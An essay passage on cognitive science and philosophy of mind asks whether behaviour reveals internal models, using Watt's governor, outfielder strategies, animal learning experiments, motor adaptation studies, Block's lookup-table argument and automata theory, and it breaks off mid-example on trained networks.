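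Allen could avoid obstacles without predicting where a person would walk, because it would measure the distances again a second later. Brooks advised using "the world as its own model". Another of his robots, Herbert, collected soda cans. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and its arm pulled back whenever the hand had grasped something. If a person put a can between its fingers, Herbert took it, although no part of the robot had planned for this.

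The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a similar case in 1995 with a much older machine. In a cotton mill, a steam engine drove a heavy flywheel that had to turn at a steady speed while the steam pressure and workload kept changing. Van Gelder first imagined a computer controlling the speed. In Bechtel's account in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, the computer would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how much the pressure should change and how far to move the valve, move it, and start again.

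James Watt's governor does none of these calculations. The flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve, and the engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop, the valve opens and the engine speeds up. *What else could it be?* (2010), a summary of van Gelder's paper, points out that the computer would always have a delay between measuring and adjusting, whereas the governor has no such separate steps.

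If the spindle turns at a steady rate Ω, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical given by cos θ = *g*/(*l*Ω²), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *l* is the length of the arms. With half-metre arms and one turn per second, the angle is about 60°. The arms rise to about 66° if the spindle turns 10% faster and fall to about 52° if it turns 10% slower. The governor sets the valve using only this angle, and no part of the device calculates what speed the engine will reach once the valve has moved.

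The third example is a baseball fielder who has to reach a high ball before it lands. One explanation, which *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* attributes to Saxberg, is that the fielder sees the ball's initial speed and direction, uses them to simulate its flight internally, and runs to the predicted landing place. But a fielder can also succeed with a rule that the physicist Seville Chapman proposed in 1968.

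We can picture the ball's image rising on an upright screen in front of the fielder. The height of the image is proportional to the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. For this example, we ignore air resistance and the height of the fielder's eyes, and round gravity to 10 metres per second squared. A ball that leaves the bat at 20 metres per second upwards and 20 metres per second forwards then lands 80 metres away after four seconds. The table gives the height of the image for fielders who stand still at three distances from the batter.

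| Fielder's distance | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Motion of the image | Where the ball goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 | Speeds up | Over the fielder |
| 80 m | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Steady | To the fielder |
| 90 m | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Slows down | In front of the fielder |

For someone standing where the ball will land, the height of its image at time *t* is *gt*/2*v*, where *v* is the ball's forward speed, so the image rises at a constant rate. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* gives the general rule. If the image's acceleration is positive, the ball will fly over the fielder, who should run back. If it is negative, the ball will land in front, and the fielder should run forward. By adjusting their speed to keep the image rising steadily, fielders arrive in time for the catch without working out where or when the ball will land. For balls hit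 to one side, they can also keep the ball at a constant bearing.

### Does the governor represent the engine's speed?

Van Gelder concluded that the governor controls the engine without any representations. Bechtel disagrees and thinks the angle of the arms represents the flywheel's speed.

Van Gelder argues that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that they don't need the word. They describe the arms rising with the engine's speed and the valve closing as a result, and anyone who didn't understand the device would first need to know how the arms' angle registers the speed. Van Gelder also argues that correlation is not enough for representation, and the 2010 summary adds that ice cream consumption correlates with accidental deaths but doesn't represent them. Bechtel agrees, but in the governor the valve linkage uses the angle. The flywheel's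 speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the linkage could use.

Van Gelder's remaining arguments concern how the arms and the engine interact. The arms lag behind when the speed changes, so their angle is often slightly wrong. Bechtel answers that representations can be late or mistaken and still be representations. Van Gelder's deepest objection is that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he considers too subtle for one simply to stand for the other. Bechtel sees no reason why the angle cannot stand for the speed while also influencing it.

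Bechtel has the better case under the conditions that philosophers usually set for representation. The angle of the arms carries information about the engine's speed, it moves the valve, and Watt put the arms there for that purpose. One could object that the conditions are too easy to meet if a pair of swinging weights can meet them, but that would be a reason to revise the conditions and wouldn't show that Bechtel misapplied them.

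Even so, the angle represents only the engine's current speed. The governor cannot use it to predict what would happen if the valve opened further, so it has a representation but no internal model in Craik's sense. Brooks denied that his robots used representations in the traditional sense, but Allen's sonar readings carried information about where obstacles were and steered it away from them. Chapman's fielder must register whether the ball's image is speeding up, which indicates where the ball will land relative to the fielder. The fielder gets this information about the future without simulating the ball's flight. The control examples are therefore strong evidence that some tasks need no predictive model, but much weaker evidence that they need no representation.

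### How far the control examples go

Even if Chapman's rule works, real fielders may not rely on it. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* cites several studies in which catchers adjusted their running speed so that the acceleration of the ball's image stayed close to zero. But *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball* describes a rival view, from Chodosh and colleagues, that fielders such as Willie Mays look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. *The predictive outfielder* objects that rules like Chapman's leave out the prediction needed to cope with delays in planning a movement. Supporters of the rules reply that constant correction can handle the delays.

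Even if every good fielder runs an internal simulation, a robot that followed Chapman's rule could catch many of the same balls, so a catch alone would not show that the catcher had predicted the landing place. Likewise, an AI system's success at one narrow task doesn't require a predictive model if some simpler rule would do as well. This conclusion hardly depends on blindsight, because Watt's governor would still keep the engine steady without predicting anything if all the patients turned out to have been dimly aware of what they saw.

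The examples are also limited because, in each one, the thing to be controlled is present and keeps sending signals. Fielders can use Chapman's rule to decide how to run, but not whether a ball is worth chasing, which depends on how fast they can run and accelerate. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that people do not base that judgement on the image's acceleration. Bechtel mentions Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio's suggestion that some tasks, such as long-range planning, are "representation hungry" because they involve things that are not present to be sensed. He adds that some tasks that seem representation hungry may turn out not to be.

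Brooks's own laboratory ran into this limit. Around 1990 his student Maja Matarić built Toto, a robot that followed walls much as its predecessors might have. She also wanted it to return to places it had visited but could no longer sense, so she had it store landmarks as it passed them and link neighbouring ones. Toto found its way back by using these links, which formed a simple map.

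## How do experiments on animals and people tell a model from a habit?

In 1904 a Berlin horse called Hans became famous for answering questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him, and Hans seemed able to add, handle fractions and read dates. A commission of experts found no trickery, and Hans often gave strangers the right answer when von Osten was away.

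The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In one test, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them, so nobody present knew the sum. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer and nearly always wrong when they didn't. He also did badly when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst eventually found that Hans began to tap when people leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and stopped when they raised their heads a little at the right number. Pfungst could start and stop him by making the same movements on purpose.

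Pfungst used behavioural evidence alone to settle whether the horse Clever Hans could do sums. When the questioner knew the answer, a horse that could do sums would tap the same number of times as one that watched the questioner's head. Pfungst therefore also tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer, because only a horse that could do sums would then tap correctly.

### Rats that learned a maze without a reward

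In the 1920s many psychologists thought that a rat learns a maze because food at the end strengthens the turns that led to it. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions, once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day on. By the twelfth day the third group was making about as few errors as the group that had found food from the start. Tolman concluded that these rats had learned the layout while they wandered and used it once they had a reason to.

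A simple habit learner would not improve so suddenly. Suppose it gives each turn a value and, after every run, moves that value towards the value of whatever came next. After the first run with food, only the last turn gains value, because every earlier turn led only to more maze. The second run passes some of that value back to the turn before, and so on, so the improvement should spread backwards from the food over many days. A learner that credited all its recent turns at once would improve faster, but it would also credit the wrong turns it had made that day.

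In 1993 Peter Dayan described a learner that would pass Tolman's test without storing which corridors connect, an explanation Tolman did not consider. For each place, the learner stores how often it tends to reach every other place from there. When food appears at the end of the maze, every junction that usually leads there becomes more valuable at once. But the learner would do badly if somebody closed a corridor, because its stored figures would be out of date until it had made more runs.

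Tolman and Honzik built a maze with a short, a medium and a long route to food, in which the short and medium routes shared their final stretch. When they blocked the short route before that stretch, the rats took the medium one. When they blocked the shared stretch, most of the rats went straight to the long route, although they normally preferred the medium one. If the rats had only learned to rank the three routes, they would have tried the medium one next. Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success.

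In a better-known experiment from 1946, Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered 18 new paths that fanned out. The largest share of the rats, 36%, chose a path that pointed almost directly at the food. But this experiment had a more obvious weakness, because a lamp shone near the food throughout and the rats could have headed for the light without any map.

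### Pressing a lever for food that has become unpleasant

A rat that presses a lever for food may expect the food, or it may press because pressing has brought food before. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson distinguished the two by making the food less desirable while the rats were away from the lever, a method known as outcome devaluation. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing and received another kind for free. The researchers then made the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods, until they refused it. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced anything. Rats that had learned to dislike the food they used to earn pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food.

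The lever gave no food during the test because a rat that received the unpleasant food after pressing could have learned from that alone that pressing was now a bad idea. Without food, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that this food was now unpleasant. The free food provided a comparison in which both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain why only one group pressed less.

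Adams reported the following year that the result depended on practice. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing as before. Before devaluation, an observer would have seen both groups pressing a lever for food.

Researchers have found it harder to produce the same change in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five experiments in which extra practice failed to make people insensitive to devaluation. Insensitivity is also less informative than sensitivity, because a rat that keeps pressing after devaluation may still encode a model of what the lever does without using it. If the rat stops, it has shown that it used a model, although that model need only contain the link between the lever and the food.

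### The two-step task

Devaluation works once per animal, since the rat soon learns that the lever no longer delivers anything. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a task that gives people a similar test on every trial. A person first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state X 70% of the time and to state Y 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. In either state, they choose again and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so people always benefit from continuing to learn.

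Suppose someone chooses A, lands in Y by the rare route, and wins. Assume that they had valued everything at 0.5 and that the win raises the value of whatever they credit to 0.7. A model-free chooser credits the option they picked. A is now worth 0.7 and B is still worth 0.5, so they choose A again. A model-based chooser credits state Y and works out which option is more likely to lead there:

- A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56
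- B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

So they switch to B, even though they have just won with A. If they had won nothing, the value of Y would have fallen, and they would have stayed with A to avoid Y.

| What happened last time | Model-free chooser | Model-based chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Common route, won | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare route, won | Repeats | Switches |
| Common route, lost | Switches | Switches |
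| Rare route, lost | Switches | Repeats |

The results from Daw's volunteers fell between the two columns. Winning made them more likely to repeat a choice, but the effect was smaller if they had arrived by the rare route. Daw and colleagues concluded that people combine the two methods, and many laboratories adopted the task to measure how much a person or an animal plans.

In 2015 Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed that a chooser can produce the model-based column without planning. They simulated one that uses the last result as a cue for its next choice. It follows four rules: after a win in X choose A, after a win in Y choose B, after a loss in X choose B, and after a loss in Y choose A. It can learn these rules by trial and error, because they pay off slightly more often than the alternatives, and it never has to predict where A or B leads. The rules match the model-based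 column in all four rows of the table. The problem is most serious for animals, which often practise the task for thousands of trials and so have time to learn such rules.

Changing the routes can still distinguish this chooser from a planner. If A starts to lead mostly to Y, a planner who notices can adjust at once, but the four rules will give the wrong choice until the chooser relearns them. Akam and colleagues later included such reversals in a version of the task for mice.

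The original analysis can also make people seem to plan less than they do. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed in 2020 that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can produce the mixed pattern that Daw found. When they explained the task more fully, their volunteers' choices looked almost entirely model-based.

### After-effects in a force field

Researchers who study reaching movements have argued about models for longer, and have considered more rival explanations. In 1994 Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi had people hold the handle of a robot arm and reach for targets. The robot then began to push on the hand with a force that depended on the hand's speed and direction. At first the force bent people's paths into hooks, but after several hundred reaches the paths were nearly straight again. The researchers then switched the force off without warning on some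 trials, and the hand curved the opposite way.

The after-effect showed that people had been pushing back in advance against a force they had learned to expect. If they had instead straightened their paths by stiffening their arms, which would resist a push from any direction, their arms would also have moved straight when the force disappeared. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi called what people had learned an internal model of the force field.

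"Internal model" can mean two things. *Motor Learning*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sets out the standard account, in which the cerebellum uses a forward model to make predictions and an inverse model to turn a desired result into a motor command. The inverse model is a policy. After-effects show that this policy has changed, but not that a forward model changed it.

The difficulty is easier to see in a simpler task. Suppose a person reaches for a target straight ahead while the experimenters rotate the cursor 30° to the right of the hand. Someone who adjusts the policy directly might correct a fifth of each error. After missing by 30° to the right, they aim 6° to the left. The cursor then misses by 24°, so they move their aim another 4.8° to the left. Someone with a forward model first predicts that the cursor will follow the hand. After the first miss, they revise the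 prediction by a fifth of the error and expect the cursor to land 6° to the right of the hand, so they aim 6° to the left. The two people will make the same movements on every trial, and both will miss to the left when the experimenters remove the rotation.

In *A neural implementation model of feedback-based motor learning*, Feulner, Perich and colleagues (2025) built a learner of the first kind. They trained a neural network to steer a simulated hand using feedback about its position error that arrived 120 milliseconds late. They then rotated the feedback by 30° and let the same error signal adjust the network's connections. The network had no separate forward model, but it gradually learned to start its reaches in the right direction, and it had to unlearn the correction when the rotation was removed. Monkeys do both. So a learner can adapt to a rotation, and then have to readapt when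 it ends, without a separate forward model.

### What happens in a mirror

In a 2013 chapter, Haith and Krakauer attributed adaptation mainly to changes in a forward model. Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith argued the opposite in *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?* (2021). They pointed out that the two explanations predict very similar behaviour in the usual experiments, so they chose a task with mirror-reversed feedback, where the predictions would differ.

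Suppose the hand lands 5° to the right of a target straight ahead, so the cursor appears 5° to the left. A person who adjusts the policy directly sees a miss to the left and moves the hand further right. If they again correct a fifth of the error each time, the hand goes 6° to the right on the next reach, then 7.2°, and after ten corrections it is 31° off. With ordinary feedback, the same rule would have cut the error to about half a degree. A person who plans with a forward model should learn from the same misses that the cursor now moves left when the hand moves right. Once the model includes this, they will choose commands that bring the cursor back to the target, and their errors should shrink.

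In three experiments with 47 people, Hadjiosif and colleagues found that errors grew, as direct adjustment predicts, and that the differences between targets also fitted that account. The errors levelled off after the initial worsening, whereas in the simple calculation they grow without limit.

The prediction for the forward model depends on what the model can learn. If it could learn only that the cursor lands some number of degrees to one side, it would lead to the same corrections in the mirror task as direct adjustment does, for the same reason as in the rotation task. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that people choose their movements using a forward model that can quickly learn that left and right have swapped.

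Conscious strategies might also have affected the result. Wang and Taylor tried to exclude them by using the cursor that people could not steer. Thirteen people each made more than 3,600 reaches over three days. The hand drifted in the unhelpful direction by about 16° at the end of the first day, 14° at the end of the second and 11° at the end of the third. Only one person finished with a slight drift the other way. This is good evidence that the unhelpful drift does not come from strategy. It is weaker evidence about whether a forward model could eventually learn the reversal, because the cursor went to the same place whatever the hand did, so people could not learn how their hand movements affected it.

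Wilterson and Taylor, whose volunteers did control the cursor, think the implicit part faded over five days because the process was suppressed. Yet people can learn to make quick corrections in a reversed world. In *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives*, when the target jumped, trained volunteers often corrected their reach in the right direction without any response in the wrong one. The paper's explanation is that the brain can re-estimate which way an error will change when a command changes. Reversing prisms flip that direction, but goggles that shift or magnify the view don't, so people can adapt to the goggles without a new estimate.

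### A forward model that also goes the wrong way

Garibbo, Ludwig and colleagues (2022), in *What deep reinforcement learning tells us about human motor learning and vice-versa*, turned this idea into a new rival. A learner that wants a higher reward *r* has to know how *r* changes with its action *a*. If *y* is where the cursor lands, the answer has two parts:

d*r*/d*a* = d*r*/d*y* × d*y*/d*a*

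The term d*r*/d*y* gives the direction the cursor should move to get closer to the target, and d*y*/d*a*, which the learner has to estimate, gives the direction the cursor moves when the action changes. In ordinary model-based reinforcement learning, both terms come from the learner's forward model, including its prediction of where the cursor will land. Garibbo and colleagues designed a learner that uses the forward model only for d*y*/d*a* and takes d*r*/d*y* from where the cursor actually landed.

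Under the mirror reversal, this learner sees the cursor to the left of the target and wants to move it right. Its forward model has not yet learned the reversal, so it still predicts that moving the hand right will move the cursor right. The learner moves its hand right, and the error grows. It recovers only when the forward model has learned the new direction.

The simulation also showed that people do not behave like standard learners of either type. The ordinary model-based learner kept improving after the reversal because it corrected the miss it predicted rather than the one that occurred. Two model-free learners also kept improving. They learned only from a reward based on the distance between cursor and target, which a mirror doesn't change. So people's wrong-way drift is not a sign that they learn like ordinary model-free systems.

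Garibbo and colleagues had to make three changes to their learner before it matched the human results. They slowed the learning of its forward model dramatically, limited its response to large errors, and gave it a sense of hand position that did not depend on vision. Because the match took so much adjustment, it is weak evidence that people learn this way. But the mirror experiment no longer shows that implicit adaptation works without a forward model, since a learner that relies on one can make the same mistake. Garibbo and colleagues have not shown that a forward model is necessary either, and they note that the brain might learn d*y*/d*a* directly from experience.

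In *Mirror Reversal and Visual Rotation Are Learned and Consolidated via Separate Mechanisms*, Telgen, Parvin and Diedrichsen introduced the idea that people learn mirror reversal by building a new controller instead of recalibrating the old one. But people could also keep the old controller and deliberately aim at a different place. In *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control*, Yang, Cowan and Haith therefore had people follow a target that never stopped moving, which left too little time to work out a new aim. People who had practised with a rotation showed an after-effect of about 25°, while those who had practised with a mirror showed none. Yang and colleagues concluded that the mirror group had built a new controller. When a reviewer asked why this was the only alternative, Yang and colleagues replied that learning must involve adapting an existing controller, giving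 it a different goal, or building a new one, and that their results ruled out the first two.

That argument works only if the list of candidate explanations is complete. The experiments themselves have held up well. Stiffness alone still cannot explain the after-effects in the force-field experiment, and a ranking of routes alone still cannot explain why a rat skips the medium one. The conclusions that failed were mostly ones that researchers accepted because they had eliminated every other explanation they could think of. In the maze example, adding the agent with the huge table to the candidates halved the probability of a map, even though there was no new observation.

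### One implicit process or two?

In most of the experiments on mirrors and rotations, researchers assumed that a single process remains once conscious strategy is removed. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, found evidence of two. One, which they call implicit recalibration, makes the body carry out a chosen movement accurately. The other, implicit aiming, affects which movement people choose.

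To isolate implicit aiming, they showed the cursor 1.5 seconds after each reach, a delay that almost eliminates recalibration. They rotated it by another half a degree on each trial, up to 70°, and later reduced the rotation to 25°. At three points they hid the cursor and told people to reach directly for the target. People still missed by 10° to 14° in the direction that had compensated for the rotation. But after a sudden 70° rotation, people had been able to drop almost all of their correction when asked.

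Wang and colleagues suggest that people attribute part of the error to the experimenters' interference and part to their own inaccuracy. When told to reach directly for the target, they stop correcting for the interference but continue to correct for what they take to be their own bias. To test this, the researchers gave one group a detailed description of the coming rotation and told another that people's movements tend to become biased with repetition. Both groups then experienced the same rotation. Compared with the original experiment, the after-effect was 6.4° smaller in the group that expected a rotation and 9.2° larger in the group that expected a bias.

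A sceptic could say that people had failed to switch off a conscious strategy. Wang and colleagues reply that people dropped the strategy easily after the sudden rotation, and that the story they heard should not have changed how well they could drop it. Neither reply seems decisive, because a correction adopted all at once is probably easier to abandon than one that built up half a degree at a time, and people who know about the rotation may find it easier to recognise what they should stop doing.

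Their third experiment is harder for the sceptic to explain. The rotation was 30°, and the target appeared only a quarter of a second before people had to move, which left little time for strategy. People who saw the delayed cursor learned faster when they met the rotation again after unlearning it. People who saw an immediate cursor that they could not steer, which isolates recalibration, learned less the second time. A single implicit process would have to account for both results. Earlier studies disagreed about whether implicit learning is faster the second time, and Wang and colleagues suggest that those studies measured different mixtures of the two processes.

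One-minute breaks also affected the two groups differently. People with the delayed cursor lost 6.8° of their correction after the first break but only about 2° after each later one, while people with the cursor they could not steer lost about 4° every time. Wang and colleagues compared these patterns with two computer models. In the first, the learner infers which of several situations it is in and retrieves what it learned there. A break makes this inference less certain, but the effect shrinks as the new situation becomes familiar. This model reproduced the shrinking losses and the faster relearning. The second model has no representation of situations, only groups of simulated neurons that learn and forget at different rates. It reproduced the steady losses and the poorer relearning.

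If both are right, one implicit process depends on a simple model of the circumstances and the other does not, so there may be no single answer to whether implicit adaptation uses an internal model. But Wang and colleagues could test only the neuron-based model on both kinds of feedback, and it failed with the delayed cursor. They could not run the situation-based model on the cursor that people could not steer, because that model learns from the relation between hand and cursor, and there was none in that condition.

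## Why can different mechanisms produce the same behaviour?

In the maze and reaching experiments, researchers could usually design another test to separate a new explanation from the older ones. But if two mechanisms give the same output for every input, no test of outputs can tell them apart. Such mechanisms are behaviourally equivalent, even though they can work in very different ways.

### A machine that looks up its answers

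In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation by looking up every reply. A large team of programmers first lists every hour-long conversation in which one party's remarks all make sense. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth. The programmers thought of every reply in advance, including any good puns. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", although it converses as sensibly as a person. Whether behaviour is intelligent, he therefore argued, depends partly on what produces it.

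Block estimated that a lookup table for an hour's conversation would need about 10^1500 entries. Modern language models read and write text in word pieces. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces and receives inputs of exactly 100 pieces, roughly a short paragraph. A table with one entry for each possible input would need 50,000^100 entries, or about 10^470, and each extra piece of input would multiply that number by 50,000.

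The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) calculated in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* how long such a machine could keep talking if it used the whole universe as its memory. He counted only plausible English, which carries about five bits of information per word, because most strings of words are gibberish. He generously allowed the machine 10^200 bits of storage. The number of possible conversations doubles with every bit of conversation, so even this memory runs out after about 670 bits, or some 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

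In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber shortened the limit further. His revised figures gave 37 seconds for a memory the size of the universe. But the machine has to fetch its answers, and no signal travels faster than light. Any storage more than 37 light-seconds away is therefore useless in a 37-second conversation. Losing that storage shortens the conversation, which puts more storage out of reach. The limit settles at about 27 seconds, or 18 under a stricter physical bound on how much information fits into a region of space. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre could keep up a conversation for less than six seconds. Better engineering would hardly help, because doubling the storage adds only 0.06 seconds.

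A small table could still pass a short test if it happened to contain the right answers. Shieber's argument therefore requires randomly drawn questions that the machine's builders cannot foresee. If a machine could pass fewer than half of all possible tests, its chance of passing more than 75 out of 100 random ones would be less than 1 in 500. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that without such questions, a language model may have seen the test in its training data, like a student who has found the answer key online.

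Block anticipated the objection about size. He was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition, even if nobody could build it. Shieber agrees that the machine is conceivable. But his reply succeeds for anyone who wants to know how a real system works, because they can ignore mechanisms that cannot exist. The reply does rely on a fact about the inside of the system, that its memory is limited. Block points out that anyone who adds such a condition is no longer judging by behaviour alone.

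### What must a smaller system be doing?

Many of Block's readers have drawn the stronger conclusion, from the size of the table, that a compact program that could converse like a person would need representations of abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason. Scott Aaronson describes this view in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He finds it interesting but declines to endorse it as a test of whether a program is sentient.

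The size argument supports only the weaker claim that the system compresses, meaning that it uses some regularity to produce a great many answers from much less stored information. A table for adding any two numbers of up to 50 digits would need 10^100 entries, but a child with a pencil needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. The child's method does not predict what will happen in an environment. The wall-follower in the maze is even more compact, with one rule and no map.

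A compact system may also model something other than what an observer expects. Block imagined a computer that tracks every particle in a person's body and types whatever the person's fingers would type. It would not need a table that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, because it could keep solving the same equations. Its programmers would have given it a very detailed model of a body, and it would contain knowledge of Paris only because the person's brain did.

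McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that even the giant table is as mindless as Block thought. Suppose scientists had a working computer model of a human mind. An automatic procedure could convert it into a table of everything it could say in an hour, much as programmers store the results of a slow calculation to save time. McDermott argues that anyone who granted mental states to the original program should grant them to the converted one. The argument is less convincing for internal models. If someone filled in a table of turns from a map, the table would contain the results of planning, but an agent that looked up its turns would not be predicting anything.

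A real language model can be part lookup table and part internal model. Millière and Buckner treat Block's machine as the hypothesis that evidence must rule out. They note that neural networks can memorise the answers to millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no rule to find, and that language models can reproduce long passages of their training text. But they conclude that language models also combine patterns flexibly enough to produce new text, and Yetman also rejects the view that the models only look things up. Some current models have built-in tables. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) studies DeepSeek, Qwen and LongCat models that look up stored entries for short runs of word pieces. Short runs avoid the explosion in the number of possible entries, since 50,000 pieces form only 2.5 billion pairs. Such a model might answer one question mainly from its table and another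 mainly by computation, so evidence about how it does one task may not apply to another.

### Odd and even

In a much smaller example, two machines behave identically but work differently inside. Each has a button and a light that reads "even" or "odd", depending on how many times somebody has pressed the button. One machine has two internal states and switches between them with each press. The other counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and then returns to 0.

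| Presses | State of the two-state machine | State of the four-state machine | Light on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | Even |
| 1 | B | 1 | Odd |
| 2 | A | 2 | Even |
| 3 | B | 3 | Odd |
| 4 | A | 0 | Even |

Every press changes both lights, so the machines will always agree. But the four-state machine also encodes information that never affects its light. Anyone who opens it after an even number of presses can tell whether that number is divisible by four. If a technician moves the machine from state 0 to state 2, nobody watching from outside will notice, whereas a move from 0 to 1 will make every later reading wrong.

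In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about such machines by pressing buttons and watching outputs. He proved that for any finite set of tests, some machine that behaves differently from the one tested would have given the same results. For example, a light might alternate correctly for a thousand presses and then stick. So a finite set of tests cannot establish how a machine will behave later. A separate problem is that even complete knowledge of a machine's behaviour would not reveal the mechanism that produces it.

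Knowing a limit on the machine's size can let an observer predict its later behaviour. Suppose an observer knows that a machine has at most four states and sees its light alternate correctly over four presses. That gives five readings, counting the one at the start, so the machine must have been in some state twice. The light was the same both times, so an even number of presses separated the two visits. From then on the machine can only repeat that alternating cycle. The observer can therefore conclude from four presses that the light will always be right, but can't tell whether the machine has two states or four.

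Such an exhaustive check is impractical for a large AI system. Vorobeva, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025), in *Behavioral Evidence is Still Insufficient to Identify Consciousness*, cite a proof by Iris van Rooij and others that the size of a representative sample grows exponentially with the complexity of the behaviour. Shieber's 100 tests were enough for his purpose because he wanted only to show that a machine could handle at least half of all possible tests. Ruling out rare failures takes far more testing.

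Soon after Moore's paper, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that complete knowledge of behaviour does determine the smallest machine that could produce it, apart from the names of its states. Two histories are equivalent if the same further inputs always lead to the same outputs. No presses and two presses are equivalent, because the light will be the same in both cases after any number of further presses, but no presses and one press are not. The smallest machine has one state for each group of equivalent histories.

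Any machine with the same behaviour, however large, must be in different states after histories from different groups, because if it were in the same state, it would do the same thing from then on. Behaviour can therefore prove that a machine distinguishes odd histories from even ones. The machine may also make further distinctions, such as between 0 and 2.

Richer behaviour can require a machine to make many distinctions. To always report correctly what it would see after any series of moves through a maze, a machine would have to distinguish any two places from which the same series of moves could lead to different sights. Some tests of language models rely on this theorem.

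The theorem doesn't require the distinctions to take any particular form. A third machine could make a mark on a long paper strip at each press and count the marks whenever it has to set the light. The strips for odd and even histories differ, so the machine meets the theorem's requirement, but nothing in it stands for "odd" until it has counted. A chatbot is similar as long as it can access the whole conversation each time it writes a word piece. The text already preserves every distinction the theorem requires, so the theorem doesn't show that the network has computed any of them. Li and colleagues meant their definition of a world model to exclude cases like this.

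### Changing the code and the process together

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they argued about whether people think in pictures. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had shown people pairs of drawings and asked whether they depicted the same object from different angles. People took about a second longer to answer for every additional 60 degrees between the two views. At least two mechanisms would produce this delay. People could be turning a mental picture at a steady speed, or they could be storing the object as a list of the positions of its corners and updating the list a few degrees at a time.

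John Anderson generalised the point in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978). Behavioural data, he argued, can test a representation only in combination with a process that operates on it. If a theorist changes the representation, a suitable change in the process can keep the predictions the same. Suppose the original theory applies a process *T* to an internal code, and a function *f* translates each code into a new one from which the old code can be recovered. The new theory can then use the process

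*T*′ = *f* ∘ *T* ∘ *f*⁻¹

which translates the new code back into the old one, applies the original process and translates the result forward again. If the system also translates its inputs and outputs, nobody can tell the theories apart by their answers.

Suppose one calculator stores 8 and 4, multiplies them and displays 32. Another stores each number as the exponent of a power of two, so 8 becomes 3 and 4 becomes 2. It adds these to get 5 and displays the value of 2^5, which is also 32. The calculators reach the same answer by different operations, and describing either operation is of little use without also saying how the calculator stores numbers.

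Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that this translating should take time, so reaction times could reveal the imitation. This works if the new system carries out the extra steps. The second calculator doesn't carry them out, because it uses addition instead of translating back, multiplying and translating forward. Anderson denied only that behaviour alone could decide between theories, and accepted that efficiency, simplicity and physiology could favour one over another.

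A designer can also imitate delays. McDermott notes that a lookup table built to pass for somebody's aunt would have to store the timing of each reply, because she would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. A human brain has no obvious reason to contain fake delays, so reaction times are better evidence about people than about a machine built to imitate them.

### Networks that agree but work differently

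Training can produce equivalent systems without anyone designing them that way. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and Jacob Andreas trained small networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. The networks learned to give the right answers and typically represented the numbers as points on circles, but they used these circles in different ways.

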